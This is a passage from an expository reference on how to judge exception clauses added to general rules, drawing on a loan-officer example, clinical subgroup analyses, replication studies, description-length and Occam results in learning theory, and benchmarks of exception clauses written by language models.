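The label makes a difference of 40 percentage points before any new cases arrive, but almost none after the exception has fired correctly five times. The proportions are invented, but the gap would shrink in the same way with other proportions, unless one kind of exception were almost never predictive.

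The before-or-after label is still somewhat useful for judging the speaker. An officer whose early exceptions keep predicting new cases correctly probably has good reasons for them and deserves more trust the next time. Eric Barnes has defended a similar view, that a successful prediction also supports the background beliefs that led someone to make it.

#### What scientists think

Scientists themselves disagree about timing. Schindler, in *Predictivism and avoidance of ad hoc-ness*, surveyed 492 natural and social scientists and 86 philosophers of science.

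| | Natural scientists (214) | Social scientists (278) | Philosophers (86) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly predicted new phenomena are better evidence | 54.7% | 36.4% | 54.7% |
| Both kinds count the same | 33.6% | 42.5% | 32.6% |
| Known phenomena that a theory explains are better evidence | 11.7% | 21.1% | 12.8% |
| Ad hoc hypotheses should never be used | 26.2% | 24.6% | 18.6% |
| They can be used under certain circumstances | 54.2% | 62.9% | 61.6% |
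| They are nothing to worry about | 19.6% | 12.5% | 19.8% |

Of all 492 scientists, about 44% preferred predictions. Schindler asked those who would sometimes allow ad hoc hypotheses when they would do so. Common answers were that the hypothesis should be testable and temporary, and that its author should admit it was ad hoc. A dated log and a test on new cases would satisfy all three conditions.

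The respondents volunteered through mailing lists, social media and university departments, so the percentages may not represent scientists in general. They also measure opinion, so testing whether late exceptions really do worse requires cases where people stated exceptions and someone checked them.

### "The drug works, except in patients with X"

Medicine has many such cases. A clinical trial randomly assigns patients to a treatment or a comparison group. Researchers often then divide the patients by age, sex or type of illness, and report that the treatment works in some subgroups but not others. Such a claim is a main clause with an exception.

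The best-known warning comes from ISIS-2, a trial of aspirin in about 17,000 people with suspected heart attacks. *Current misconception 3* (Peto, 2011) gives the figures. Within a month, 804 patients given aspirin had died of vascular causes, as had 1,016 in a comparison group of nearly the same size. The researchers then divided the patients by astrological sign, looked for the signs with the least promising results and combined them. Among patients born under Libra or Gemini, there were 150 deaths with aspirin and 147 without. Among those born under the other ten signs, there were 654 deaths with aspirin and 869 without.

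"Give aspirin, unless the patient is a Libra or a Gemini" thus fits the trial data better than the plain rule. Nobody believes it, because the researchers chose the signs after seeing the deaths and because birth signs have no plausible connection with aspirin. More plausible exceptions can do harm. *A Critical Examination of Subgroup Analyses* describes a 1978 trial of aspirin after minor strokes, in which 179 of the 585 patients were women. The trial suggested that aspirin did not help women, so the US Food and Drug Administration approved it for this use in men only, and did not include women until 1998.

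Researchers rarely check subgroup claims in later studies, and the results have been discouraging. The abstracts of one set of 64 trials contained 117 such claims, but tests of whether the treatment's effect differed between subgroups supported only 46. Researchers had planned 13 of those 46 analyses in advance. Only 5 of the 46 were tested again in later trials or pooled analyses, and none were corroborated. In *Replication and Impact of Positive Secondary Findings*, Rashedi, Zahedi Tajrishi and colleagues examined 174 heart and stroke trials that had missed their main goal. Of these, 93 still reported a positive finding in a planned subgroup or on another planned outcome. Such findings led to new trials in only 2 cases but contributed to changes in professional guidelines in 12.

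#### Planning a question without predicting the answer

*The hazards of chasing subgroups in neutral stroke trials* (Bath, Howard and Hacke, 2025) describes five treatments that showed no clear benefit overall but seemed to help some patients. Each was then tested in a second trial on roughly the kind of patients it had seemed to help.

| Treatment | Who seemed to benefit | Subgroup defined in advance? | Second trial |
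|---|---|---|---|
| Piracetam | people treated within 7 hours | no (the plan said 6 hours) | stopped early as futile, never published |
| Clomethiazole | people with severe strokes | yes, but the second trial used a different definition | no clear benefit |
| Surgery for bleeding in the brain | people with bleeding near the surface | yes | no clear benefit |
| Glyceryl trinitrate | people treated within 6 hours | yes | no clear benefit |
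| Nerinetide | people not given the clot-dissolving drug alteplase | yes | no clear benefit |

The clearest exception clause concerns nerinetide. Among patients who had not received alteplase, 59.3% had a good outcome with nerinetide and 49.8% with a placebo, while patients who had received alteplase did not benefit. Some patients had less nerinetide in their blood after alteplase, which was a possible mechanism. The researchers then ran a trial of 850 patients without alteplase, in which 54.6% of those on nerinetide and 54.3% of those on placebo had a poor outcome.

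These second trials recruited people to whom the exception did not apply, so they mostly tested the main clause. If nerinetide doesn't help patients without alteplase either, the exception was protecting a false claim that the drug works, which is very close to what Popper objected to.

Bath and colleagues chose their five examples to illustrate a problem, so the failure of all five doesn't show how often such claims fail. But they know of no successful pair in stroke research. A trial that found no clear benefit may also have been too small to detect one. Combining the patients with bleeding near the surface from the two surgery trials gives a borderline result in favour of surgery.

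Four of the five subgroups were defined in advance, but defining a subgroup only commits researchers to asking a question. The alteplase comparison was in the analysis plan, yet nobody expected the difference. The first glyceryl trinitrate trial tested 15 subgroups, and Bath and colleagues calculate a 54% chance that at least one would look significant by luck (1 − 0.95¹⁵). Peto therefore advises researchers to name one subgroup in advance, together with the direction of the expected difference. The same standard suits the officer's log. If the officer writes only "we will look at job length, district and age" before any defaults, a later exception about job length does not count as early, because the entry does not state who will default.

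By that standard, early exceptions are very rare in cancer research. *Differential Treatment Effects of Subgroup Analyses in Phase 3 Oncology Trials* (Sherry, Hahn and colleagues, 2024) found 101 claimed differences between subgroups in 55 trials. Researchers had predicted the direction of 1 difference in advance, and probably of 6 more. Trials that missed their main goal ran about two more subgroup tests on average than the others, as we would expect if some researchers were looking for a subgroup in which the treatment worked.

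Sherry and colleagues rated 94 of the 101 claims as having low or very low credibility. Their criteria include whether researchers predicted the direction in advance, along with chance, earlier evidence and the number of subgroups tested, so the ratings don't show that late exceptions fail on new patients. Isolating the effect of timing would require retesting many predicted and unpredicted subgroup claims on new patients, which is difficult because there are too few second trials.

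### Exceptions offered for failed replications

Psychologists have tested an exception more directly. In 2015, the Reproducibility Project: Psychology reported that many repeats of published experiments had failed to find the original effect. Commenters suggested that these repeats failed because they were too small and had not followed expert advice on their design. This amounts to claiming that the effects are real, except when replicators use a poor method.

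*Many Labs 5* (Ebersole, Mathur and colleagues, 2020) repeated ten replications to which the exception should apply. The original researchers had objected to the design of all ten, and only one of the replications had found a statistically significant effect. Ebersole and colleagues revised the designs, had experts review them before collecting any data, and ran both the revised and unrevised versions in several laboratories. If the exception were right, the revised versions should have produced clearly larger effects.

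The revised designs did little better than the unrevised ones. Ebersole and colleagues report a median effect of 0.05 with the revised designs and 0.04 with the unrevised ones, measured as a correlation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The median in the original experiments was 0.37. Larger samples did not restore the effects either. The medians cover ten effects, so a better design may have mattered for one or two of them, but the exception was a poor general explanation of the failures.

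*Many Labs 5* reports that the original researchers had raised some of these exceptions before data collection began for the first replications, although commenters offered the general explanation only after those replications failed. Stating an exception in advance evidently didn't make it correct. Comparing the revised and unrevised designs was informative because it varied the condition named in the exception and kept the rest of the experiment as constant as possible.

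### How a late exception can earn credit

A late exception can go through the same test. The officer fixes the wording of the six-month clause, the coder records the date, and from then on only new loans count. If the clause is right about the next three people it applies to, the result favours 60% precision over 10% by a factor of 216, the same as for an early exception. If the officer changes "six months" to "a year" after Bauer defaults, the count restarts at zero for the new wording. A speaker who rewords a clause after every failure, as language models sometimes do, will never build up a record.

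Cordella and Cappelli (2026), in *Intercepting the Kangaroo*, used this procedure for rules that a language model proposed late. A program had to learn an invented language by showing an informant scenes of shapes that varied in colour, movement and number, and noting which words the informant used. At first the program considered only simple meanings, such as "red and fast". But the informant used one word, NUR, only when a scene had more objects than the one before. The informant used another, GUMO, for odd numbers of triangles and even numbers of circles. Eventually, the observations contradicted every simple meaning.

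A language model then read the observations and proposed up to five new rules. The program discarded any rule that conflicted with an old scene. For each remaining rule, it recorded predictions for four new scenes before asking the informant about them. It could accept a rule only if all four predictions were right and the informant used the word at least once, so that a rule could not pass by predicting that the informant would never use the word.

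Each model had 60 chances to learn a hard word. Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in 11 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 43. Because of its tests, the program never accepted a wrong rule from either model. It is unclear how much the four fresh scenes helped exclude wrong rules, since the check against old scenes had already removed most of Haiku's proposals. The experiment also tested whole rules rather than exception clauses.

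Another of Cordella and Cappelli's experiments shows why the fresh cases need careful selection. The program accepted at least one wrong meaning in 12 of 50 runs when it chose test scenes at random, but in none of 50 runs when it chose scenes on which the remaining meanings disagreed. In one of the failures, the program was deciding between "red and fast" and "red triangle", and the informant used the word for only one test scene, a fast red triangle, which fits both meanings. An applicant from district 12 with a new job would be just as unhelpful to the loan officer, who needs applicants like Lind and Marsh, to whom only one of the two clauses applies.

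When the speaker is a language model, the log also needs the exact prompt and the code that reads the model's answers. Sonnet's success rate on NUR went from 30% to 0% to 90% as Cordella and Cappelli revised the prompt and code, although the model stayed the same. One early version cut off Sonnet's reasoning before Sonnet reached an answer.

Requiring four correct predictions out of four would be too strict for loans. The informant in the hard-word experiment never made a mistake, whereas even a good exception will often be wrong about individual borrowers. A clause with 60% precision would pass that test only 13% of the time. The coder could instead wait until the clause has fired 20 times and require at least 7 of those cases to be true exceptions. A clause with 60% precision would then pass more than 99% of the time, and one that only matched the 10% base rate would pass about once in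 400 attempts.

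## Judging an exception when new cases are scarce

An exception can take years to apply 20 times. If the six-month clause applies to 2% of applicants, and a branch receives 200 applications a year from people who earn above 40,000, the clause will apply about four times a year. The coder will need five years of applications, plus the time the loans take to succeed or fail. Meanwhile, the officer has to decide whether to use the clause.

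Two checks can partly substitute for new cases. The coder can compare the exception's length with the length of a list of the failures it covers, and can check whether the exception's condition explains anything besides those failures.

### Counting the bits

Suppose a bank branch has lent to 400 people with incomes above 40,000, and five of them defaulted. Its files record 64 yes-or-no attributes for each borrower, such as "started the job less than six months ago" and "lives in district 12". The loan officer wants to add an exception that covers the five defaults.

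A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, and picking one of N equally likely options takes log₂ N bits. There are about 83 billion ways to choose 5 borrowers out of 400, so listing the defaulters takes

log₂ C(400, 5) ≈ 36.3 bits

Naming one of the 64 attributes takes log₂ 64 = 6 bits. If the five defaulters, and nobody else, have that attribute, a 6-bit exception replaces a 36-bit list of the defaulters.

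Few real conditions match the defaulters exactly. If the attribute also holds for three people who repaid, the officer has to specify which three of the eight they were. That takes log₂ C(8, 3) = 5.8 bits, for a total of about 12. The table shows how many bits are needed with an attribute that holds for 20 of the 400 borrowers, depending on how many of the five defaulters are among those 20.

| Defaulters among the 20 | Bits to name the attribute | Bits to pick them out of the 20 | Bits to pick the other defaulters out of the remaining 380 | Total |
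|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.0 | 13.9 | 0 | 19.9 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 12.2 | 8.6 | 26.8 |
| 3 | 6.0 | 10.2 | 16.1 | 32.3 |
| 2 | 6.0 | 7.6 | 23.1 | 36.7 |
| 1 | 6.0 | 4.3 | 29.7 | 40.0 |

The attribute has to cover at least three of the five defaulters before it beats the plain list. (These totals leave out the few bits needed to say how many defaulters each group contains.)

Neither a saving in bits nor a precision above the base rate shows that the officer should refuse everyone who meets the condition. In the first row, refusing them all would turn away 15 people who repaid.

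### Conditions that fit by chance

Suppose that none of the 64 attributes is related to repayment, and that each holds for 5% of borrowers, independently of the others. A counterexample will still have 64 × 0.05 = 3.2 of these attributes on average. An officer who searches Novak's file for something unusual will therefore usually find it, and can base a plausible exception on it.

One irrelevant attribute is much less likely to cover several counterexamples than to cover one. On average, 0.16 of the 64 attributes will hold for two given defaulters, 0.008 for three, and 64 × 0.05⁵ = 0.00002 for all five. If all five defaulters share an attribute, chance is a very poor explanation. So a short exception can have strong support as soon as the officer writes it, even though every counterexample it covers came first.

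Counting bits and counting chance fits are nearly the same calculation, because each bit saved halves the number of irrelevant attributes we would expect to fit equally well. An attribute shared by 20 borrowers, including all five defaulters, saves 16.4 bits, and 1/2^16.4 is about 0.00001. The table's figure of 0.00002 differs slightly because the table fixes the number of borrowers at exactly 20.

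Longer exceptions lose this support quickly. The officer could join three attributes with "or", as in "unless the applicant has a new job, moved home recently or is self-employed". There are 41,664 ways to choose three attributes from 64, and a set of three irrelevant ones covers about 14% of borrowers. On average, about 2.5 of these combinations will cover all five defaulters by luck. The bit count agrees. Naming the three attributes takes 15.3 bits and picking the five defaulters out of about 57 borrowers takes 22.0, for a total of 37.3 bits, one more than the plain list. (Long exception formulas written by language models do tend to fail on new cases.)

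Both calculations can go badly wrong in two ways. First, they treat the five defaults as separate events. If all five people worked at the same factory, the employer, the district and perhaps the start date will all fit the defaults, but the coder really has only one counterexample. Second, the calculations depend on the officer's vocabulary. An officer who may invent new attributes can define "high-turnover profile" as whatever the five defaulters have in common, and then name it in 6 bits. The coder should count the bits in the full definition unless the list of attributes existed before anyone looked at the defaults.

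On the officer's original 20 loans, the list of names is the shortest of the three repairs. Listing Novak takes log₂ 20 = 4.3 bits, while the six-month clause, like any general exception, has to name one of the 64 attributes, which takes 6. One default is too little evidence to justify the extra bits.

### Description length as a method

Jorma Rissanen developed the general principle of choosing the theory with the shortest description length, which is the number of bits needed to write down the theory plus the number needed to write down the data with the theory's help. In *Inferring Decision Trees Using the Minimum Description Length Principle*, Quinlan and Rivest (1989) applied it to decision trees, which sort cases through a series of questions.

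They imagine two people with copies of the same table, except that the second person's copy lacks the column of answers. The first person sends a tree, with a default answer at the end of each branch, and then a list of the cases on each branch where the default is wrong. If a branch has n cases, of which k are exceptions, the list costs

log₂(b + 1) + log₂ C(n, k)

where b is the largest number of exceptions possible. The first term pays for saying how many exceptions there are, and the second for saying which ones. Under this scheme, including the cost of the tree's structure, the attribute that covers all five defaulters among its 20 borrowers saves about 10 bits instead of 16.

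Quinlan and Rivest's example is a table of 14 Saturday mornings, with the weather on each and whether it suited an unnamed activity. A tree that splits on outlook, and then on humidity or wind, gets all 14 right. Describing the tree takes 18.2 bits, and recording that it has no exceptions takes another 5.6, for a total of 23.8. Sending the 14 answers directly would take only 14 bits. The method therefore rejects the perfect tree and gives the more common answer for every morning.

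Counting bits in the same way also rules out a version of the officer's list of names, a tree that uses the row number as an attribute and gives every morning its own branch. The tree would make no errors, but describing the branches alone would take 27 bits.

Description length penalizes a theory for its complexity, as does the Akaike criterion, which Hitchcock and Sober recommend against overfitting. The size of the penalty is a matter of judgement, because giving a condition a short code amounts to treating it as plausible before seeing the data. Quinlan and Rivest compared their trees with those of an established program, C4, on six collections of data, and their method did about as well on most of them. On the last two, its trees were probably too small, and their error rates on new cases were 17.9% and 20.5%, compared with 13.6% and 14.9% for C4. Counting the bits for exceptions twice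 reduced the error rates to 11.5% and 13.5%, but Quinlan and Rivest had little theory to justify the change.

#### The fault Quinlan found

Quinlan (1994), in *The Minimum Description Length Principle and Categorical Theories*, reported that a common way of applying the principle could select theories that predict poorly, and that adding a simple bias improved the results. Quinlan (1995), in *MDL and Categorical Theories (Continued)*, replaced that ad hoc bias with a new encoding that brought similar benefits. Across 25 real data sets, the new encoding produced a small but useful gain in accuracy.

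Pfahringer's *Compression-Based Pruning of Decision Lists* proposes a different remedy, encoding the errors separately for each rule instead of in one list for the whole theory. This can change whether an exception looks worth keeping. Suppose the officer refuses all 20 borrowers in the first row of the table above. That rule makes 15 errors, and identifying them among all 400 loans takes 89 bits, so the exception looks far worse than the 36-bit list. Identifying them among only the 20 borrowers the exception applies to takes 13.9 bits, so the exception looks valuable.

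Pfahringer also found that penalising long rules did the most harm on small collections, where a substitute for new cases would be most useful. On a collection of 57 Canadian labour settlements, which the program had to label good or bad, shortening the rules to minimise description length raised the error rate from 14.9% to 33.3%. On soybean diseases, the error rate rose from 7.8% to 27.8%. The method did well on every collection with more than 1,000 training cases.

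Pfahringer then dropped the explicit penalty for the length of each rule's conditions. The error rate on the labour collection fell to 14.6%, and the rules for most collections were still about half as long as before. The simpler formula still discouraged unnecessary rules, because each rule creates another group of cases whose answers must be encoded.

Saving many bits is therefore evidence for an exception, but a coder should not treat saving none as evidence against it. When an exception saves no bits, as with the six-month clause on 20 loans, there may just be too little data to show that it is good.

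### What the Occam theorems guarantee

Computer scientists have proved that short rules which fit the data tend to predict new cases. They call this an Occam result, after the principle that simpler explanations are better. *Occam's Razor*, a textbook chapter on learning theory, proves it in a few lines.

1. Fix a set of N possible rules before seeing any data.
2. Call a rule bad if it is wrong on more than a share ε of the population.
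3. A particular bad rule gets m independent cases all right with probability at most (1 − ε)^m.
4. The probability that at least one bad rule does so is therefore at most N × (1 − ε)^m.

There are at most 2^b rules exactly b bits long, so if the rules are short, there are few of them. A rule that gets every case right is then unlikely to be a bad one that fit the cases by chance. The guarantee also holds if the rules get longer as the data grow, provided their length grows more slowly than the number of cases.

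A table that stores every case doesn't satisfy this condition, and according to the chapter, we should not expect it to predict anything. Similarly, if an officer adds a name to a list after every default and defaults stay at about 1% of loans, the list grows in proportion to the number of loans, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will predict new cases.

The theorem is little help in judging an individual exception, even a short one. Suppose one of the 64 attributes fits the five defaulters exactly, so that the rule with this exception gets all 400 loans right. The formula gives 64 × 0.982⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.045, so there was less than a 5% chance that any of the 64 rules with a true error rate above 1.8% would get all 400 right. But the theorem limits the error of the whole rule, and the main clause alone was already wrong on only 1.25% of the loans, so the theorem can't establish that the exception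 improved the rule. The count of chance fits is more useful here because it concerns only the five cases the exception has to explain.

#### Exception lists in the converse theorem

In *On the necessity of Occam algorithms*, Board and Pitt (1992) proved a partial converse. For many kinds of rule, if any efficient method can learn to predict well, then some efficient method can also find a short rule that fits all the data. This holds for classes of rules that are "closed under exception lists", meaning that a program can take any rule in the class and any finite list of cases, and quickly produce another rule in the class that gives the opposite answer on exactly those cases. Decision trees and computer programs are both classes of this kind.

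The proof uses the kind of exception this reference treats as a warning sign. A learning method first finds a rule that is wrong on a small share of the sample, and the proof then adds every error to the rule as a listed exception. The list stays short relative to the sample because the permitted share of errors shrinks as the sample grows. If that share is 1/√m for a sample of m cases, for example, a sample of 400 needs at most 20 listed exceptions, and a sample of 10,000 needs at most 100.

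Board and Pitt allowed the complexity of the resulting rule to depend on δ, the accepted probability that the method fails. The original definition of an Occam method did not allow this, but later work relied on the two being equivalent. *On the equivalence of Occam algorithms* (Keinath-Esmail, 2023, revised September 2025) shows that the converse still holds when the complexity doesn't depend on δ.

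The theorems connect learning with compression for whole rules, but they can't show whether a particular exception will predict new cases. In the converse, the first rule makes all the predictions, and the listed exceptions only correct its errors on the sample. A rule can therefore meet the theorem's standard for compression even when all its exceptions are memorised cases.

### When memorising a rare case helps

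However, memorising can sometimes improve predictions. Vitaly Feldman (2020), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, considers populations made up of many groups, most of them rare. A sample from such a population will contain only one case from many of the groups. That case may be the only evidence about how to treat its group, so a method that dismisses all such cases as flukes will be wrong about the groups that matter.

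If we ignore one-case groups, the share of future cases that the rule gets wrong as a result is roughly the number of those groups it gets wrong, multiplied by the share of future cases we expect from each one. Suppose the 400 borrowers include 20 people who are each the only member of their occupation, such as one puppeteer and one beekeeper. If the rule is wrong about all 20, and each occupation will supply one in 800 future applicants, the rule will be wrong about 20/800, or 2.5%, of future applicants. That is twice the main clause's error rate in this branch.

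Feldman's argument depends on several conditions:

- Rare groups have to make up a substantial share of the population when added together. If nearly everyone belongs to a few large groups, ignoring the rest costs little.
- Members of a group must usually have the same right answer. That is plausible for photographs of an unusual breed of dog, but much less so for loans, where one puppeteer's default tells us little about the next puppeteer.
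- What the method memorises has to affect its answers about similar cases. "Unless the applicant is a puppeteer" can do this. "Unless the applicant is Novak" can't.
- The learner must have no better way to work out the answer for the group, such as a general rule about irregular incomes.

Even when all these conditions hold, the learner usually can't tell which single cases represent a group and which are outliers or clerical errors. It has to memorise both, even though many of the memorised details will never help. Feldman's result can justify keeping a whole set of untested exceptions, but it gives no reason to believe any particular one.

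### Whether the condition explains anything else

A coder can also look for support outside the loan results. The six-month clause relies on the claim that people often lose new jobs, which the coder can check against employers' records without any new loans.

Pietroski and Rey built their defence of "other things being equal" laws on a similar idea. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they consider the law "other things being equal, As are Bs" true and not empty if it meets three conditions, in simplified form:

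1. "A" and "B" are the sort of terms that can appear in scientific laws.
2. Every A either is a B, or has some independently confirmable factor that explains why it isn't.
3. The law itself explains at least something.

The second condition, the promise they compared to a cheque, does most of the work.

Schurz proved that this test is very easy to pass. Apart from the requirement about terms, a law that As are Bs passes if, for every A, some independently identifiable cause fully determines whether it is a B. The cause need not have anything to do with being an A. Suppose the officer says that, other things being equal, people whose surnames begin with N default. Each N who repays had a steady income, which explains the repayment and which payslips confirm. The opposite law, that people whose surnames begin with N repay, passes in the same way, because each N who defaults had lost a job or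 fallen ill. Since both laws can pass, the test doesn't help the officer decide whom to refuse.

The criterion is also too strict for processes that are partly random, because it requires a determining cause for every result.

#### Replies to the charge of emptiness

Earman, Roberts and Smith (2002) conclude that no repair will work. Testing a law that holds "other things being equal" requires knowing when other things are equal, and they think the phrase is too indefinite for anyone to know this. In their view, scientists who use it are only pointing towards some more respectable claim.

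One reply is to state that claim. Schurz reads "other things being equal, As are Bs" as "As are normally Bs", meaning that a high proportion of As are Bs. A coder can check this by counting. Kowalenko (2011), in *The epistemology of hedged laws*, objects that some accepted generalisations don't mean this. Biologists say that sea turtles have long lives, although predators eat, on average, 31% of green turtle hatchlings within an hour of entering the sea. The statement describes how long a turtle can live if nothing eats it, not how long most turtles live. Both readings make sense, but a bank needs Schurz's because it wants to know what will happen to most of its borrowers.

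Kowalenko replies that the scientist's statistical model defines the phrase "other things being equal". One study found that women who ate at least five ounces of nuts a week had a 34% lower risk of coronary heart disease, other things being equal. The "other things" are the factors the researchers controlled for, such as age, body mass index, smoking and high blood pressure. Anyone can test the claim by comparing groups that are alike in those respects. There is no such model for the claim that "other things being equal, nuts are fatal". Kowalenko says that researchers who add a factor replace one precise claim with another. This matches the rule that a reworded exception starts a new record.

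This is a good answer for well-documented studies, but it is incomplete. Kowalenko notes that food scientists usually remove people with nut allergies before they fit the model, based on what they already know, so part of the exception is missing from the list of factors. Earman and colleagues would also accept that a precise list is testable, but they would deny that the vague phrase had meant that list. On either view, a coder should write down the factors before looking at new results.

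Lange, who defends clauses that end in "or something like that", adds that scientists need to mention only interference that is common and large enough to matter for their purposes. An economist who says that prices fall when supply rises can leave out comets that destroy all life on Earth. A loan officer's rule can likewise leave out earthquakes, but it would be useless if it left out job losses.

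Some claims avoid the problem because they compare two situations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example that, other things being equal, more alcohol in a driver's blood makes an accident more likely. Researchers can test such claims by assigning people to groups at random, which, apart from chance differences, balances even the factors nobody has thought of. A bank can't assign start dates, so it must rely on matched pairs of borrowers.

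### Questions a coder can answer

Pietroski and Rey's criterion is more useful if the coder applies it to the exception's condition and checks successes as well as failures. Four questions cover the main points.

1. Can someone find out whether the condition holds without knowing how the loan ended? The coding sheet already requires this. "Poor financial character" fails if the officer only ever discovers it after a default.

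2. Is the condition less common among the cases that the main clause got right? Suppose two of the five defaulters had been seriously ill. Illness seems to explain their defaults, and hospital records confirm it. But if 158 of the 395 people who repaid had also been ill, illness was equally common in both groups, at 40%. Schurz's result shows why the coder has to ask this. An explanation for each failure is easy to find if nobody checks whether the same factor was present in the successes.

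3. What else should be true if the explanation is right, and is it? If people default because new jobs often end, payroll records should show that new jobs end sooner than old ones, and people in new jobs should also fall behind on rent. For the district 12 clause, the officer might predict that a local employer is cutting staff. If the officer can't name any such consequence, the exception has no support beyond the failures it was written to cover.

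4. Would the same evidence support the opposite exception? Someone could argue that people in new jobs repay more reliably because they are eager to make a good impression. If that story is as convincing as the original, neither should count for much. The coder can ask one colleague to argue for the exception and another to argue for its opposite, without telling either which one the officer proposed.

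The coder should write down the prediction in the third answer before checking it, for the same reason that the officer freezes an exception before new loans arrive. Favourable answers can then raise the starting odds that the exception is predictive. A bank can estimate how much to raise them by keeping its answers and later comparing how exceptions with and without independent support turned out.

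#### Where independent support misleads

A reason can be true and still leave an exception too imprecise to use, because independent support can show the direction of a condition's effect long before it shows the size. Suppose payroll records show that 30% of new jobs end within a year, compared with 10% of older jobs. The answer to the third question is then clearly yes. But if only half the people who lose their jobs default, and nobody else does, 15% of borrowers in new jobs will default, compared with 5% of the others. The officer is right that new jobs are riskier, but refusing everyone in a new job would turn away 85 borrowers who would repay for every 15 who would default.

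The supporting evidence may also share its source with the original failures. Suppose a second bank in the same town reports that people in new jobs default more often. If most of those people had just joined the factory that employed the first bank's five defaulters, the second bank has observed the same event again and has not independently confirmed the pattern.

An exception may be false even if the mechanism proposed to explain it is real. Some stroke patients did have less nerinetide in their blood after receiving alteplase, but the drug showed no clear benefit in patients who didn't receive alteplase either.

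Finally, a correct exception may have no explanation yet. A bank may notice that borrowers from one district default more often, years before anyone learns that their main employer has been paying wages late. That exception would score poorly on the four questions at first. If one short condition covers five separate defaults, as in the earlier calculation, the officer should keep testing it even without an explanation.

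## How exceptions written by language models fare on new cases

A bank can wait years for an exception to apply 20 times. Researchers who study exceptions written by language models can avoid the wait, because a computer can generate both the cases and the right answers. In Batzoglou's benchmark ABD, for example, a model writes one exception clause to repair a general rule in several small artificial worlds. A program then tests the clause on five worlds that the model never saw.

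### One clause for several worlds

Each of ABD's worlds contains 9 to 12 objects, with two properties and two kinds of link named only by letters, so a model can't draw on knowledge of real loans or birds. A loan version is easier to follow. Suppose the main clause is "applicants whose guarantor owns a home will repay", and one town has four such applicants. Ana, who employs a homeowner, defaults. Ben, who employs a tenant, repays, as do Cleo and Dev, who employ nobody. In a second town, which the model doesn't see, Gil employs a tenant and defaults, while Hana and Ida employ nobody and repay.

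| Exception clause | Size | Fires in the first town on | Fires in the second town on |
|---|---|---|---|
| unless the applicant employs someone | 5 | Ana and Ben (valid, one excess exception) | Gil (valid, no excess) |
| unless the applicant employs a homeowner | 8 | Ana (valid, no excess) | nobody (invalid) |
| unless the applicant's guarantor owns a home | 8 | all four (valid, three excess) | all three (valid, two excess) |

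A clause is valid in a world if it exempts every true exception there, which means its exception recall is 100%. Unnecessary exemptions don't make a clause invalid. ABD counts them separately, as the number of objects the clause exempts beyond the fewest needed to repair the rule. A clause's size is the number of symbols it contains when written in logic. For example, "employs someone" becomes "there exists a z such that x employs z", which counts as five symbols.

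Two restrictions prevent cheating. An exception clause can't name individual objects, which rules out lists like the one with Novak on it. Batzoglou also bars it from mentioning the properties or links that the main clause predicts, which rules out "unless the applicant won't repay" in the loan version.

The benchmark has 600 tasks built on seven default rules. Each task presents six to nine worlds on average, and the same clause must be valid in all of them. In 195 tasks, every fact is given. In the other 405, some links are unknown. Suppose Ana's file doesn't show whether she employs anyone. In 243 "partial" tasks, a clause is valid if it works for at least one way of filling in the gaps, so "unless the applicant employs someone" covers Ana because she might employ someone. In 162 "skeptical" tasks, the clause must work for every way of filling them in, so this one fails because Ana might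 employ nobody. One of the published skeptical worlds has ten unknown links, which can be filled in 1,024 ways.

### From the prompt worlds to the fresh ones

Batzoglou tested eleven models between January and March 2026, so the results don't cover models released since. Each model answered each task once, without feedback. Even for the worlds in the prompt, GPT-4o found a valid clause in only 19.8% of tasks, and Hermes 4 in only 2.3%. The table shows the other nine models.

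| Model | Valid on prompt worlds | Valid on fresh worlds | Valid clauses that survived | Excess exceptions per prompt world | Excess exceptions per fresh world | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.8% | 62.2% | 63.1% | 1.05 | 2.24 | 14.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 98.0% | 69.7% | 71.2% | 1.30 | 2.37 | 12.3 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 95.9% | 80.6% | 83.9% | 1.55 | 2.64 | 10.8 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 95.2% | 82.2% | 86.1% | 1.51 | 2.54 | 11.0 |
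| GPT-5.2 | 92.2% | 61.5% | 66.0% | 1.25 | 2.45 | 22.0 |
| Grok 4 | 89.4% | 59.1% | 65.3% | 1.21 | 2.32 | 17.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 85.2% | 24.8% | 28.5% | 0.42 | 1.37 | 65.9 |
| Gemini 3 | 76.9% | 49.6% | 62.5% | 1.23 | 2.13 | 16.6 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 71.5% | 64.8% | 89.7% | 1.84 | 2.85 | 11.1 |

Success on the prompt worlds poorly predicted success on the fresh ones. Opus 4.6 fell from first on the prompt worlds to fifth on the fresh ones, and GPT-5.4 fell furthest. Kimi K2 Thinking, the worst of these nine on the prompt worlds, came fourth on the fresh ones.

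A clause survives only if it is valid in all five fresh worlds, which is a strict standard. If clauses had the same chance of failing in each world, independently of the others, GPT-5.4's survival rate of 28.5% would mean that its clauses were valid in about 78% of fresh worlds (0.285 to the power of 1/5), compared with 91% for Opus 4.6 and 97% for Grok 4.1 Fast. In practice, the failures cluster, and some clauses fail in all five worlds.

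Clauses that were valid on both sets of worlds were also less precise on the fresh set, where most models' clauses had nearly one more excess exception per world.

On fresh worlds, some clauses became invalid, and others stayed valid but had more excess exceptions. Which problem was worse depended on how many of the facts the model was given. When Opus 4.6 was given every fact, its clauses were valid on the fresh worlds in 87% of tasks, but the valid ones had 1.34 more excess exceptions per world. In the skeptical tasks, the increase was only 0.25, but the share of valid clauses fell from 99% to 49%. Across all eleven models, Batzoglou counts 58% of the skeptical clauses that failed on fresh worlds as invalid in most of them.

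In one skeptical task, two clauses that did equally well on the prompt worlds differed on fresh ones. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 each wrote a clause that repaired all five prompt worlds with five exceptions, the fewest possible. The clauses were also similar in size, at 18 and 19 symbols. In the loan version, Opus 4.6's clause would read "unless the applicant owns a home, has at least one guarantor, and has only guarantors who own homes". GPT-5.2's would read "unless the applicant's only guarantor owns a home". On the fresh worlds, Opus 4.6's clause was valid in all five and again needed five exceptions, while GPT-5.2's failed in one.

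### Long clauses break, and broad ones can't

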